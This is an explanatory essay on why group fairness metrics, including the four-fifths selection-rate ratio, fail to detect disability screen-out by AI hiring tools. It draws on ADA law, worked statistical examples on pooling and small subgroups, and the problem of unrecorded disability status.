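# Why Group Fairness Metrics Fail for Disability and What Individual Assessment Requires of AI

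## What group fairness metrics measure and what disability law asks

Employers use hiring software to scan résumés, score recorded interviews, and test skills such as memory through games. To find out whether a tool discriminates, auditors usually compute a group fairness metric, a number that compares the tool's outcomes or errors between groups, such as women and men, or disabled and non-disabled applicants. This practice developed alongside the law on race and sex discrimination and suits it well enough. The main US disability statute, the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA), instead protects a person with a disability against losing a job that she could do, however well other disabled people fare. It often requires the employer to change the test or the job so that she can succeed.

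An employer tests applicants' memory with a video game and rejects anyone who scores below 90 percent. A blind applicant is rejected because she cannot play the game, although she may have an excellent memory and be able to do the job. This example comes from *The Americans with Disabilities Act and the Use of Software, Algorithms* (2022), guidance from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. Suppose that before the employer bought the game, an outside auditor compared the pass rates of men and women, and of several racial groups, and correctly found them nearly equal. The game could pass this bias audit and still reject a blind applicant who could do the job, because playing it requires sight.

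### Three ways to compare groups

Suppose a tool gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, intended as an estimate of the probability that the applicant is qualified, and the employer selects everyone above a cut-off. Researchers have proposed many fairness metrics for such a tool, and three examples show how they vary.

The selection-rate ratio needs the least information. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the employer selects, and the ratio divides this by the rate of the most selected group:

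selection-rate ratio of group *g* = P(selected | *g*) ÷ P(selected | most selected group)

(The vertical bar means "given".) The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb that flags any ratio below 0.8. pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment*, a leaflet for applicants about to take the company's hiring tests, describes such a ratio as a sign of potential bias.

Nothing in the ratio depends on who deserved selection. Equal opportunity, in the technical sense that the fairness literature gives the phrase, does depend on it. Qualified applicants must have the same chance of selection in every group:

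P(selected | qualified, group *a*) = P(selected | qualified, group *b*)

Statisticians call this probability the true positive rate. Calibration within groups concerns the score and leaves the cut-off aside. A score of 0.8 should mean the same thing whoever receives it, so that 80 percent of the people with that score are qualified in each group:

P(qualified | score = *s*, group *g*) = *s*, for every score *s* and every group *g*

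Here is an invented tool that hands out only two scores, 0.8 and 0.2. The employer selects everyone with 0.8.

| | Non-disabled | Disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 200 |
| Qualified applicants | 440 | 82 |
| Score 0.8, selected | 400 | 70 |
| Qualified among the selected | 320 | 56 |
| Score 0.2, rejected | 600 | 130 |
| Qualified among the rejected | 120 | 26 |
| Selection rate | 0.40 | 0.35 |
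| True positive rate | 320 ÷ 440 = 0.73 | 56 ÷ 82 = 0.68 |
| Share qualified at score 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Share qualified at score 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The selection-rate ratio is 0.35 ÷ 0.40 = 0.875, so the tool passes the four-fifths rule. It is also perfectly calibrated. It narrowly fails equal opportunity, because a qualified disabled applicant has a 68 percent chance of selection, compared with 73 percent for a qualified non-disabled applicant.

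People disagree about which of these metrics should take priority, but settling that dispute would not help the blind applicant. If the two columns matched in every proportion, the tool would score perfectly on all three metrics and still reject 24 of the 88 qualified disabled applicants. Some of those rejections would be ordinary misjudgments, like those that lead the tool to wrongly reject 120 non-disabled applicants. Others might be of people who could not see the screen. The metrics would count both kinds of rejection in the same way.

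### Disparate impact by race and sex

The selection-rate ratio came out of employment law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers from discriminating by race, color, religion, sex or national origin, including through disparate impact, which is disproportionate harm to a protected group from a rule that is neutral on its face. A minimum height for recruits is the standard example. The rule doesn't mention sex, and a woman rejected under it cannot show from her own rejection that it disadvantages women. Showing that requires counting how many women and how many men the rule excludes.

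*DOJ and EEOC Shake Up Employment Discrimination Landscape*, from the law firm Hinckley Allen, describes the three steps of a disparate-impact claim. The plaintiff first shows that a particular practice has a disparate effect. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does, the plaintiff can still win by identifying an equally effective practice with less disparate effect. Groups are compared at the first step, where the four-fifths rule gives a rough idea of how large a gap should cause concern. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies jointly adopted in 1978, according to the National Law Review. Equal opportunity and calibration entered the debate later from computer science, where work on particular groups has also focused mostly on race and gender.

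New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. DCI Consulting Group's *New York City Local Law 144 "Bias Audit" for HireVue* (2023) reports one for a large vendor of video interviews and tests, using data on applicants from across the country in 2021 and 2022. For the assessment of "communication" in intern and new-graduate jobs, the ratio for women against men was 0.98. The lowest ratio among racial groups with enough data was 0.87, for Asian applicants, and the lowest among combinations of race and gender was 0.82, for Asian women. Every ratio for that assessment passes the four-fifths rule, though a few small groups in other assessments had ratios of 0.79. The city's rules require comparisons by gender, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, but not by disability, so an employer can comply fully without anyone checking how disabled applicants fared.

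Federal policy on disparate impact is changing. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), whose opinions guide the executive branch, concluded that the EEOC's reading of disparate impact under Title VII, including the Uniform Guidelines, is unconstitutional. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* says the guidelines had pressured employers into racial discrimination. A separate National Law Review article reports that the EEOC's regulatory agenda then projected a final rule in November 2026 to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines, effective January 2027. Disparate impact is written into Title VII itself, and *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026), an analysis in the Daily Report, argues that liability will outlast the guidelines.

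The direct effect for disability should be small. The Uniform Guidelines have never covered disability discrimination, as the EEOC notes, and the ADA has its own provision on selection criteria. An auditor who applies the Guidelines' 0.8 threshold to disabled applicants is using it for a purpose the Guidelines don't cover.

### What the ADA protects

Under the ADA, a disability is a physical or mental impairment that substantially limits one or more major life activities, such as seeing, reaching, speaking, concentrating or the operation of major bodily functions. The impairment does not have to be permanent or severe, and its effects are assessed as they would be without treatment. An impairment with symptoms that come and go counts if it substantially limits a major life activity when active, so a person with epilepsy can have a disability even in a month without seizures. The statute also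 covers people with a record of such an impairment and people whom an employer regards as having one. Many common conditions qualify, and the people who have them may share little beyond the legal status. The Department of Justice's *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and Disability Discrimination in Hiring* lists diabetes, cerebral palsy, deafness, blindness, autism and mental health conditions as examples, and adds that a disability affects each person differently.

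The ADA does not require employers to hire someone who cannot perform a job's essential functions, meaning its core duties, even with accommodation. Taking payments is an essential function for a cashier, but standing for hours is only how most cashiers do it. The EEOC gives the example of a screening chatbot that rejects a wheelchair user for being unable to stand for long periods, when a lower cash register would have let the applicant do the job.

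A reasonable accommodation is a change to a test, job or procedure that gives a disabled person an equal chance. An employer must provide one unless it would cause undue hardship, meaning significant difficulty or expense, but never has to lower its production standards or drop an essential function of the job. Accommodations can change either the test or the work. An applicant with limited use of her hands might answer a timed knowledge test aloud, because typing the answers would make it partly a test of her typing. Someone with post-traumatic stress disorder may score badly on a test of ignoring distractions, and the score may accurately predict how he would do in a noisy office. But it is a poor predictor of how he would do at a quiet workstation with noise-cancelling headphones, which the employer may have to provide.

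The legal term for what happened to the blind applicant is "screen out", which occurs when a disability lowers someone's result on a selection criterion, or stops them meeting it, and they lose an opportunity as a result. The blind applicant could not take the test at all. Other applicants take the test and get a wrong score, as may happen when interview software infers problem-solving ability from the speech patterns of a person with a speech impediment. Screen out can also occur when the data are correct. For example, a chatbot that rejects everyone with a long gap in employment will reject a person who stopped work for medical treatment.

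In October 2026, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and its Northern California affiliate asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate Criteria Corporation, which sells Emotify, a test whose subject matter may itself be a barrier. Candidates match facial expressions to descriptions of emotions. The ACLU (2026) alleges that the exercise closely resembles clinical diagnostic tests for autism and may screen out qualified autistic people. The claim depends on whether those people are qualified, because screening someone out is unlawful only if they could perform the job's essential functions, with a reasonable accommodation where the law requires one. The employer also has defences based on the needs of the job.

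### Two different questions

A group fairness metric compares outcomes across groups, but a screen-out claim under the ADA depends on whether an employer wrongly excluded a particular disabled applicant. An employer can do well on one and badly on the other. If a job consists of driving a delivery van, the selection rate for blind applicants will be zero, and so will the ratio, but no one has been wrongly excluded. In the memory-game case, the ratio for disabled applicants as a whole might be 0.95, but the blind applicant still has a strong complaint.

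The EEOC says that a tool advertised as "bias-free" may still screen out people with disabilities. The vendor has typically compared average results across racial groups or between the sexes and adjusted the tool to shrink the differences. Doing the same for disability could still leave people screened out, because a disability may lower one person's score "regardless of how well other individuals with disabilities fare on the assessment". Fixing the tool for one condition is not enough either. The Department of Justice gives the example of a state transportation agency that designs its hiring technology with blind applicants in mind. The agency may still break the law if the technology discriminates against applicants with autism or epilepsy.

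Group evidence is still useful in disability cases. The ADA's provision covers criteria that screen out, or tend to screen out, an individual with a disability or a class of such individuals, and if hardly any screen-reader users pass a test, that is an excellent reason to examine it. But an acceptable ratio does not show that the tool has wronged nobody.

A pending dispute shows how much of an individual claim such ratios do not measure. The ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) concerns D.K., a Deaf Pawnee woman who had worked for the software company Intuit since 2019. She had supported a team of about 400 tax associates for three tax seasons and received a bonus every year. In 2024 she applied for promotion to seasonal manager, which required a video interview on HireVue's platform, and she asked for a human captioner. The complaint alleges that Intuit replied that the platform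 had subtitles. When she began the interview, there was no way to turn them on, so she used a web browser's automatic captions, which made mistakes. Intuit rejected her, and the feedback she received advised her to "practice active listening". The complaint also alleges that HireVue's speech recognition was likely to mistranscribe her deaf accent and so lower her score.

The law firm Fisher Phillips reports in *AI Screening Systems Face Fresh Scrutiny* that Intuit denies the claims and that HireVue says Intuit used no AI-backed assessment. If HireVue is right, the allegation about automated scoring fails, but the one about captions remains, since it would apply equally if a manager had watched the recording. The 2023 audit of HireVue's tools cannot resolve either allegation, because its data stop at the end of 2022, about a year and a half before D.K.'s interview, and include no figures on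 deafness. Even if Intuit promoted deaf and hearing applicants at identical rates, that would not show whether D.K. would have done better with a captioner or whether she could do the manager's job. A metric summarises the decisions that an employer actually made, while her claim depends partly on the decision Intuit would have made after a fairer interview.

Researchers on algorithmic fairness have given disability little attention. In *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Lenders and Oloo (2024) gathered 1,570 papers from computer science and law and labelled each by the demographic group, if any, it focused on. Eight of them, about half of one percent, focused on discrimination against disabled people. The count is somewhat rough because they worked from titles and abstracts and assigned a paper to a group only if it focused specifically on that group, so a general paper with a good page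 on disability would not count. Most papers did not focus on any group. Even in 2023 only around 10 percent did, and race and gender were well ahead of the rest. Lenders and Oloo doubt that general methods carry over to disability without special study, because disabilities vary far more widely than other protected characteristics and an algorithm can affect people with different disabilities in quite different ways.

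## How pooled results hide harm and small groups escape detection

Lenders and Oloo are doubtful about general methods because disability varies so much. An auditor who pools all disabled applicants into one group despite that variety can miss severe harm to a few of them, because it is averaged with the ordinary results of the rest of the group. Splitting them produces groups so small that even a striking result could be chance.

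### What the average hides

The pooled selection rate of disabled applicants is a weighted average of the rates of its subgroups, where a subgroup means the people who meet the same barrier in a given system:

pooled rate = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*r*ₖ

Each *r* is a subgroup's selection rate, and each *w* is its share of the disabled applicants. A subgroup with a small share has little effect on the average, whatever its selection rate.

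Suppose 1,000 non-disabled and 100 disabled people take an employer's online test. The employer selects 500 of the non-disabled applicants, or 50 percent. Of the disabled applicants, 92 face no barrier in the test, and the employer selects 46 of them, also 50 percent. The other 8 use screen readers, which read aloud what is on a screen. The test does not work with screen readers, and the employer selects none of these 8 applicants.

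pooled rate = 0.92 × 0.50 + 0.08 × 0 = 0.46

The selection-rate ratio is 0.46 ÷ 0.50 = 0.92, a comfortable pass under the four-fifths rule.

More generally, if a test excludes a subgroup that makes up a share *w* of disabled applicants and treats everyone else alike, the ratio is 1 − *w*. A test can therefore exclude up to a fifth of disabled applicants and still pass the four-fifths rule. If the barrier only halves the subgroup's chances, the ratio is 1 − *w*/2, and the test passes even when the subgroup makes up two fifths of disabled applicants. The result also depends on who applies. If 25 of the 100 disabled applicants used screen readers, the same test would exclude all 25 and fail with a ratio of 0.75.

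The employer can easily repair the pooled number without helping anyone who met the barrier. Selecting four more of the 92 would bring the pooled rate to 50 percent and the ratio to 1. De-biasing software, which adjusts a model until group averages match, can do the same thing. It usually treats disability as a single yes-or-no variable, which leaves out the kind of disability, its severity and the settings in which it matters. The adjustment may narrow a real gap in averages, but it doesn't make the test work with a screen reader.

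This concealment is one of three objections to statistical parity that Trewin (2018), then working on accessibility at IBM, raised in *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities*. Statistical parity requires groups to have roughly equal selection rates. Trewin also objects that employers often don't know which applicants are disabled, and that parity cannot allow for genuine differences between groups. The van-driving job involves such a difference, although an accommodation can remove others.

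In Trewin's example, 1,000 people apply for a job, 50 of them disabled, and an AI system picks 20 to interview. Parity requires one disabled person on the shortlist. Five of the 50 use assistive technology such as screen readers. If an inaccessible test slows their responses, the system could reject all five and still satisfy parity by picking one disabled applicant who doesn't need the technology. Checking the five separately would reveal little, because a fair system that gave every applicant a 2 percent chance of an interview would also leave out all five about 90 percent of the time (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90). It would leave out all 50 disabled applicants more than a third of the time.

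### How varied the group is

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Anniversary of Americans With Disabilities Act* (2026) reports that 45.8 million people in the United States were disabled in 2024, or 13.7 percent of the civilian population outside institutions. The figure comes from the American Community Survey, which asks six yes-or-no questions about difficulty with particular activities and counts anyone with at least one yes as disabled. EARN's *Statistics on Disability*, a guide from a resource network for employers, breaks down the 2023 answers for working-age people by type of difficulty.

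| Difficulty reported, ages 18–64 | Share of population | Employment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing | 2.0% | 59.4% |
| Seeing | 2.1% | 52.3% |
| Concentrating, remembering or deciding | 5.3% | 40.8% |
| Walking or climbing stairs | 4.3% | 30.9% |
| Doing errands alone | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Dressing or bathing | 1.7% | 17.9% |
| Any of these | 11.1% | 46.5% |
| None | 88.9% | 79.6% |

The pooled employment rate of 46.5 percent in the table reveals little about groups whose rates run from 18 to 59 percent. It is higher than four of the six rates it combines. This can happen because the 43.3 percent of disabled people who report more than one type of difficulty appear in more than one row and are less likely to have jobs. Employment rates reflect age, education and health as well as discrimination, so the table can't be used to judge any particular hiring tool.

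The size of the group also depends on the survey. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *People with a Disability* (2026), which uses the same six questions in another household survey, counts 17.4 million disabled people aged 16 to 64 in 2025, of whom 38.1 percent had jobs. EARN's figures give 22.2 million aged 18 to 64 in 2023.

Neither count matches the legal definition. The ADA has expressly covered limits on major bodily functions since Congress amended it in 2008, but the six questions don't ask about them. *Federal Surveys Undercount People with Disabilities* (*Social Security Bulletin*, 2026) estimates that if the surveys also counted everyone who had ever had cancer, diabetes, epilepsy or major depression, the share of working-age people with a disability would rise from 11 percent to about 27 percent, an increase of 33 million people.

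With a broader definition of disability, averaging hides more of the harm. Suppose the definition enlarges the group of disabled applicants in the online-test example in the same proportion, from 100 to about 245, and none of the added applicants has trouble with the test. The ratio rises from 0.92 to 0.97, even though the employer has changed nothing and the test still shuts out the same eight people.

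The variety of disabilities also limits what a model can learn. A machine-learning system finds patterns that recur in its training data, and Trewin points out that the data may include too few people with a given type and severity of disability for a pattern to emerge. If a system works badly for women, developers can add more data from women. That remedy works less well for disability because there are so many forms and degrees of it, although gathering data from particular groups, such as deaf speakers, can help those groups.

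### What splitting costs

Suppose the auditor does look at the eight screen-reader users separately. If each had a 50 percent chance of selection, the chance that the employer would reject all eight is (1/2)⁸ = 1/256, or about 0.4 percent. Auditors conventionally treat a result as evidence of a real difference when chance alone would produce it less than 5 percent of the time, so this result would qualify.

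But an auditor who splits the disabled applicants by barrier has many subgroups to test. With 20 independent tests at the 5 percent level, a fair tool has a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of triggering at least one false alarm. The usual safeguard, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 ÷ 20 = 0.0025. The probability of the eight rejections, 1/256 or about 0.0039, is above that threshold. A ninth rejection would have lowered it to 1/512, or about 0.0020, which is just under.

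*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) develops more refined procedures than Bonferroni for testing many groups together. They either certify that the groups' disparities are small or flag groups whose disparities exceed a tolerance, such as five percentage points. These procedures still depend on how many people are in each group.

Total exclusion is also the easiest harm to detect. Suppose instead that a barrier cuts a subgroup's selection rate from 50 to 25 percent, and the auditor wants an 80 percent chance of noticing. With a two-sided test at the 5 percent level and a very large comparison group, the standard approximation for the number of subgroup members required is:

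*n* = [1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.25 × 0.75)]² ÷ (0.5 − 0.25)² ≈ 29

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent threshold and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection, which statisticians call power. Correcting for 20 subgroups raises the 1.96 to 3.02 and the number required to 57.

If one applicant in 200 uses assistive technology, as in Trewin's example, an employer needs about 5,800 applicants to find 29 who do, and 11,400 to find 57. For a condition that affects one applicant in 1,000, the employer needs 29,000 and 57,000. Equal opportunity compares only qualified applicants, so measuring it requires more people. If 40 percent are qualified, the employer needs 14,500 applicants instead of 5,800. Adding non-disabled applicants hardly helps, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the small group. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia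 and colleagues, 2023) shows how to calculate the required sizes for several metrics when groups are unequal.

Competitive jobs are harder to audit. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculated the smallest group in which a test could detect a disadvantage. When a system rejects 90 percent of all applicants, the group must have at least 35 members, and at that size the system must reject every one of them. As with the eight screen-reader users, the calculation uses the chance that every member would be rejected if the group faced no disadvantage. For 35 people that chance is 0.9³⁵, or about 0.025, which is the threshold in each direction for a two-sided test at the 5 percent level. In Trewin's example, where 98 percent of applicants miss the shortlist, a similar calculation gives a minimum of about 183 people.

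Simulations confirm that detection improves slowly as groups grow. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) simulated groups whose qualified members had a 70 percent chance of a favourable decision, compared with 85 percent for the reference group. The test detected this gap in about 9 percent of runs when a group had 5 qualified members, 52 percent when it had 30, and 95 percent when it had 120. Real audits have the same problem. In a study of clinical risk models, *KAISEN* (2026) compared patients along 15 dimensions, such as type of insurance, and judged 12 of the comparisons too weak to detect a gap as large as the one observed. Finding no significant difference in those 12 would not be evidence that the models were fair.

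### Splitting at the barrier

Pooling doesn't solve the shortage of data. In the online-test example, detecting the fall in the pooled rate from 50 to 46 percent with the same 80 percent power would take about 1,220 disabled applicants, including about 98 screen-reader users. An auditor who tested screen-reader users separately would need only nine of them, even after correcting for 20 subgroups. When a barrier severely affects a few people, splitting the pool is much more sensitive, provided that the auditor separates out the affected group.

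The categories in official surveys are often the wrong place to look for harm. Suppose that 24 of the 100 disabled applicants report serious difficulty seeing. Eight are the screen-reader users, and the other 16 enlarge the text and do as well as anyone. The employer selects 8 of the 24. A fair process with a 50 percent selection rate would select 8 or fewer about 7.6 percent of the time, so the auditor finds nothing significant even without a correction. Averaging again hides the exclusion of the screen-reader users, this time within the category of visual disability.

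Screen-reader users are an obvious group to check for an auditor who knows that the test presents its questions on a screen. If the auditor names them before seeing any results, and tests only them, no correction is necessary, and 1/256 is strong evidence. Naming them afterwards would still require a correction, because an auditor who searches 20 subgroups and reports the worst has in effect tested all 20.

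Wang (2025), in *Identities are not Interchangeable*, makes a similar point about fairness research in general. Computer scientists often write their methods for an unspecified attribute, which could be race, gender or disability. Wang asks anyone who moves a method from one attribute to another to justify the move. Wang also argues that knowledge of the setting shows which groups and harms are relevant, so attention to specific groups need not multiply them without end, as many researchers fear. Here, that means running one test instead of 20. However, an auditor can only name barriers that someone has thought of.

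Rules written to avoid noisy statistics can also exclude the people most at risk. Wang notes that New York City's audit rules let an auditor omit any category that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. Even if the city extended its audits to disability and required figures for each subgroup, an auditor could omit the eight screen-reader users, who are 0.7 percent of the 1,100 applicants.

### Race and sex groups are varied too

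The same statistical problem arises with race and gender, so someone defending group metrics could reply that none of this is special to disability. "Asian" covers people of Chinese, Indian and Filipino descent, and a system may treat women of color much worse than either white women or men of color. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, count 2,592 subgroups formed by combining three yes-or-no attributes, three gender categories, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities.

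The reply is right about the arithmetic, but disability differs in how harm usually spreads within the group. Prejudice against Black applicants responds to something the prejudiced person sees in most of them, so it tends to lower many people's chances, and an average shows the harm. An inaccessible test excludes a few disabled applicants entirely and leaves most unaffected. The selection-rate ratio can be the same for both patterns. If an employer marked down all 100 disabled applicants slightly and selected 46, the ratio would be 0.92, the same as when the test excluded eight people.

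This is a difference of degree. Some harms affect disabled people widely. Trewin cites a field experiment in which applicants who disclosed either a spinal cord injury or Asperger's syndrome received 26 percent fewer positive responses from employers, although neither condition was likely to affect their work. The two conditions have little in common medically, but pooling them is a sensible way to detect prejudice against disclosed disability. Conversely, speech recognition that fails on one regional accent could harm a small part of an ethnic group while barely changing the group's average results. Pooled metrics can therefore miss harm within racial groups too, but that doesn't make them any better at finding barriers for disabled people.

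### Borrowing strength from other groups

Statisticians can often improve an estimate for a small group by using data from other groups, which is called borrowing strength. They usually do this with a hierarchical model, which assumes that the groups' rates scatter around a common pattern. The model estimates this pattern from all the groups' data and pulls each group's estimate towards it, most strongly where the group has little data. *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (2018) tried several approaches on census data and on a tool for predicting reoffending. A hierarchical version of logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, gave stable estimates even where data were very sparse. To estimate a rate for Asian women, such a model can use data on Asian people and on women.

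A simplified version of the method shows what it assumes. Treat the evidence from other disabled applicants as if it were *M* earlier applicants from the subgroup, half of whom the employer selected:

estimated rate = (*M*/2 + number selected) ÷ (*M* + number of applicants)

The employer selected none of the eight screen-reader users. With *M* = 4, their estimated selection rate is 2 ÷ 12, or 17 percent. With *M* = 40, it is 20 ÷ 48, or 42 percent. That is 0.83 times the 50 percent rate of non-disabled applicants, so a subgroup that the test excluded completely passes the four-fifths rule, as it would with any *M* of 32 or more. In a hierarchical model, the data determine the strength of the pull, which is greatest when the groups have similar results, as they will if most disabled applicants have no trouble with the test.

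Borrowing is reasonable only if the auditor had no particular reason beforehand to expect this subgroup's rate to differ from the others, an assumption statisticians call exchangeability. An auditor has an obvious reason to expect a different rate for screen-reader users taking a visual test, so it makes more sense to borrow from people who face the same barrier. If ten employers use the same test and each has eight applicants with screen readers, a vendor could analyse all 80 people together. This also assumes that the test and the way employers use its scores are similar enough across all ten.

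Ferrara and colleagues treat small samples more cautiously. Their method counts the people selected and rejected inside and outside the group, and switches to a Bayesian calculation when any of these four counts is below 30. By default, the calculation starts from a flat prior, which treats every possible selection rate as equally likely before the data come in and uses no information from other groups. For the eight screen-reader users, it gives a 95 percent interval for the true selection rate of almost zero to 34 percent. That is enough to flag a disparity if they are the only group tested, but not to show whether the assessment shuts them out or only puts them at a serious disadvantage.

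### When the numbers cannot decide

Some metrics handle small groups by making them count for less. One well-known proposal multiplies each group's disparity by its share of the population and requires the product to stay below a tolerance. For the screen-reader users, the product is about 0.007 × 0.5, or 0.004. With a tolerance of 0.01, even their total exclusion would pass. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard for the groups that fairness rules are meant to protect. The weighting also gives developers a reason not to collect more data on these groups, because a larger share tightens the requirement.

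Himmelreich and colleagues propose deciding openly who bears the burden of proof. Their "optimist" presumes that a system treats every group well enough until the data show otherwise, and their "pessimist" presumes the opposite. Suppose the selection rate for non-disabled people is 50 percent, and "well enough" means at least four fifths of that, or 40 percent. If four people in a subgroup of eight are selected, the subgroup matches the non-disabled rate, but the lower end of its confidence interval, by their formula, is 0.5 − 1.64 × √(0.25 ÷ 8), or 21 percent. The pessimist would refuse to certify the system because 21 percent is below the threshold. At the same selection rate, the subgroup would need at least 68 members to satisfy the pessimist. The optimist would rarely object to a moderate harm to eight people. For groups this small, the verdict depends mostly on the presumption, and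 choosing one is a moral decision about whether it is worse to miss a harm or to reject a fair system.

*KAISEN* reports the smallest detectable gap beside each result, so that readers can see when an audit had little chance of finding anything. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends treating a group that is too small to test as unresolved. Where there is reason to suspect harm, it recommends looking for other evidence in how the procedure works, what information it uses, and how a person's characteristics could affect the result. For the eight screen-reader users, an auditor can gather this evidence easily by opening the test with a screen reader and trying to answer the first question.

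## What happens when disability is not recorded

To count how many screen-reader users passed a test, an auditor has to know which applicants use screen readers, but employers mostly don't know this. The EEOC says in a footnote to its 2022 guidance that someone who tries out a tool on employees or other subjects generally cannot tell who has a disability. Employers can invite applicants to report their race and sex on a voluntary form, but US law restricts asking about disability, and many people would not answer.

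### Why the label is missing

The ADA sets different rules for asking about disability at three stages of employment. Before making an offer, an employer may not ask applicants whether they have a disability, but it may ask whether they can do the tasks of the job or will need an accommodation for a hiring test. After a conditional offer, it may ask about disability if it asks everyone entering the same kind of job. Once someone has started work, any question about disability must be job-related and consistent with business necessity. Hiring tools do most of their selecting before an offer, when the employer may not ask about disability.

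Federal contractors used to be a large exception. Section 503 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 requires them to take affirmative action to employ disabled people. Under a 2013 rule, larger contractors had to invite every applicant to complete Form CC-305, which asked whether they had a disability or had ever had one. Applicants could answer yes, no, or "I do not want to answer". Contractors then had to compare the share of disabled employees in each job group with a 7 percent goal. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Modifications to the Regulations Implementing Section 503 of the Rehabilitation Act* (2026) ended both requirements. The changes took effect on September 21, according to the National Organization on Disability's *What Employers Need to Know* (2026).

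The Department argues that the ADA regulates the employer's act of asking. If so, it doesn't matter that the answer is voluntary or anonymous, or that the employer wants it only for statistics. The EEOC's interpretive guidance takes the opposite view of contractors' invitations, but the Department declined to follow it. Disability:IN, a nonprofit that works with large employers, defended the form in its comments, *Proposed Revision of Information Collection Request* (2025). It argued that the ADA expressly preserves stronger protections under the Rehabilitation Act, and that a federal appeals court upheld the 2013 rule in 2014. The Department replies that the court used a deferential test that the Supreme Court has since abandoned, and that it did not consider the ADA's ban.

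Contractors may still ask about disability if they believe the law allows it. But a contractor that asks before making a job offer now relies on EEOC guidance that another federal agency has rejected, and the government no longer supplies a form for asking.

Applicants also have reasons not to disclose a disability. One disabled man told the Department that employees with non-obvious disabilities, himself included, often kept quiet because of stigma or because they doubted that answering would change anything. Such caution seems sensible, since applicants who disclosed a disability in the field experiment that Trewin cites received fewer responses from employers. Another commenter, who had worked on contractor compliance, said that people with visible disabilities often felt they had no real choice but to disclose. Records may therefore overrepresent people with visible disabilities.

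Some people who qualify under the ADA don't think of themselves as disabled. Disability:IN valued the CC-305 form partly because workers could learn from its list of conditions that theirs might count. Records also go out of date. Contractors had to ask employees again only every five years, with at least one reminder in between, so someone who became disabled a year after answering "no" could remain recorded as not disabled for years. An applicant whose symptoms come and go may answer according to how she feels that month, although she can legally qualify as disabled throughout.

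Requests for accommodation reveal some disabilities, but the ADA requires employers to keep the medical information from these requests confidential and separate from personnel files, so an auditor can't readily match it to test scores. Even with access, the auditor would identify only the people who had requested accommodation.

### How many people disclose

Disability:IN runs an annual survey of large employers. Among the companies that chose to report the figure, the median share of new hires who identified themselves as disabled rose from 2.15 percent in 2019 to 5.0 percent in 2024. Each company used its own definition of disability. The number of participating US companies tripled over the same period, from 180 to 540, and about two thirds of them reported the figure each time, so some of the rise may come from a change in which companies answered. Disability:IN attributes the rise to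 the contractor rules, which it was arguing to keep.

A disclosure rate is the share of disabled hires who say that they are disabled, and neither percentage measures that. If 5 percent of a company's new hires say they are disabled, the disclosure rate is 50 percent when 10 percent of the hires are disabled, but only 25 percent when 20 percent are. Disability:IN cites federal statistics that put disabled people at about 5 percent of the workforce, but those statistics miss many people whom the ADA covers, so they don't show that nearly everyone now discloses. The survey also covers only people who were hired, and an audit needs to know both how often they disclosed and how often rejected applicants would have.

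### How missing labels change the ratio

Suppose 1,000 people apply to one employer. The employer selects 400 of the 800 non-disabled applicants (50 percent) and 60 of the 200 disabled applicants (30 percent). The true selection-rate ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.60, far below the four-fifths threshold. But only 50 of the disabled applicants disclose their disability, and the employer records the other 150 as non-disabled.

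| Who discloses | Selected among those recorded as disabled | Selected among everyone else | Recorded ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 60 of 200 (30%) | 400 of 800 (50%) | 0.60 |
| 50, at random | 15 of 50 (30%) | 445 of 950 (46.8%) | 0.64 |
| 50, including more of the successful | 22 of 50 (44%) | 438 of 950 (46.1%) | 0.95 |
| 50, including fewer of the successful | 6 of 50 (12%) | 454 of 950 (47.8%) | 0.25 |

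When disclosure is random, the 50 are a fair sample of the 200, apart from chance. The error comes from the comparison group, because the 150 applicants who did not disclose pull its selection rate down from 50 to 46.8 percent. However few people disclose, the comparison rate cannot fall below the overall rate of 46 percent, so the ratio cannot rise above 0.30 ÷ 0.46, or about 0.65, which an auditor would still see as a serious problem.

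Selective disclosure distorts the recorded ratio much more. In the third row, the employer selected 44 percent of the disabled applicants who disclosed but only 25 percent (38 of 150) of those who did not. Yet the recorded ratio is 0.95, which would pass almost any audit.

This could easily happen if people disclose to get an accommodation. Those who ask receive a version of the test they can use, and the others struggle with the original. The fourth row shows the reverse, which might happen if the people who disclose are mostly those who face the most severe barriers, or if recruiters or language models mark applicants down for disclosing. An auditor who sees only the recorded numbers cannot tell which row describes the employer.

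### Attempts to repair the number

A survey after the job offer is on firmer legal ground than one before it, but it reaches only people the employer has already selected. In the example, even a perfect survey at that stage would find 60 disabled people among 460 successful applicants, or 13 percent. Nobody could calculate their selection rate without knowing how many disabled people applied. The old 7 percent goal for contractors used an outside benchmark instead, and a workforce made up of these recruits would have easily beaten it, even though the employer selected disabled applicants at three fifths the rate of other applicants.

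People might answer more freely if an independent body held their answers and gave the employer only totals. To calculate a ratio, that body would also need to know whom the employer selected, so it would need names or codes to link the answers to the selections. The EEOC explains that an employer can be responsible for what a vendor does on its behalf, so using an outside body may not avoid the ADA's ban. The U.S. Department of Labor says anonymity is hard to guarantee in small applicant pools. If the total for a specialised job shows one disabled applicant, the hiring manager may be able to guess who it is.

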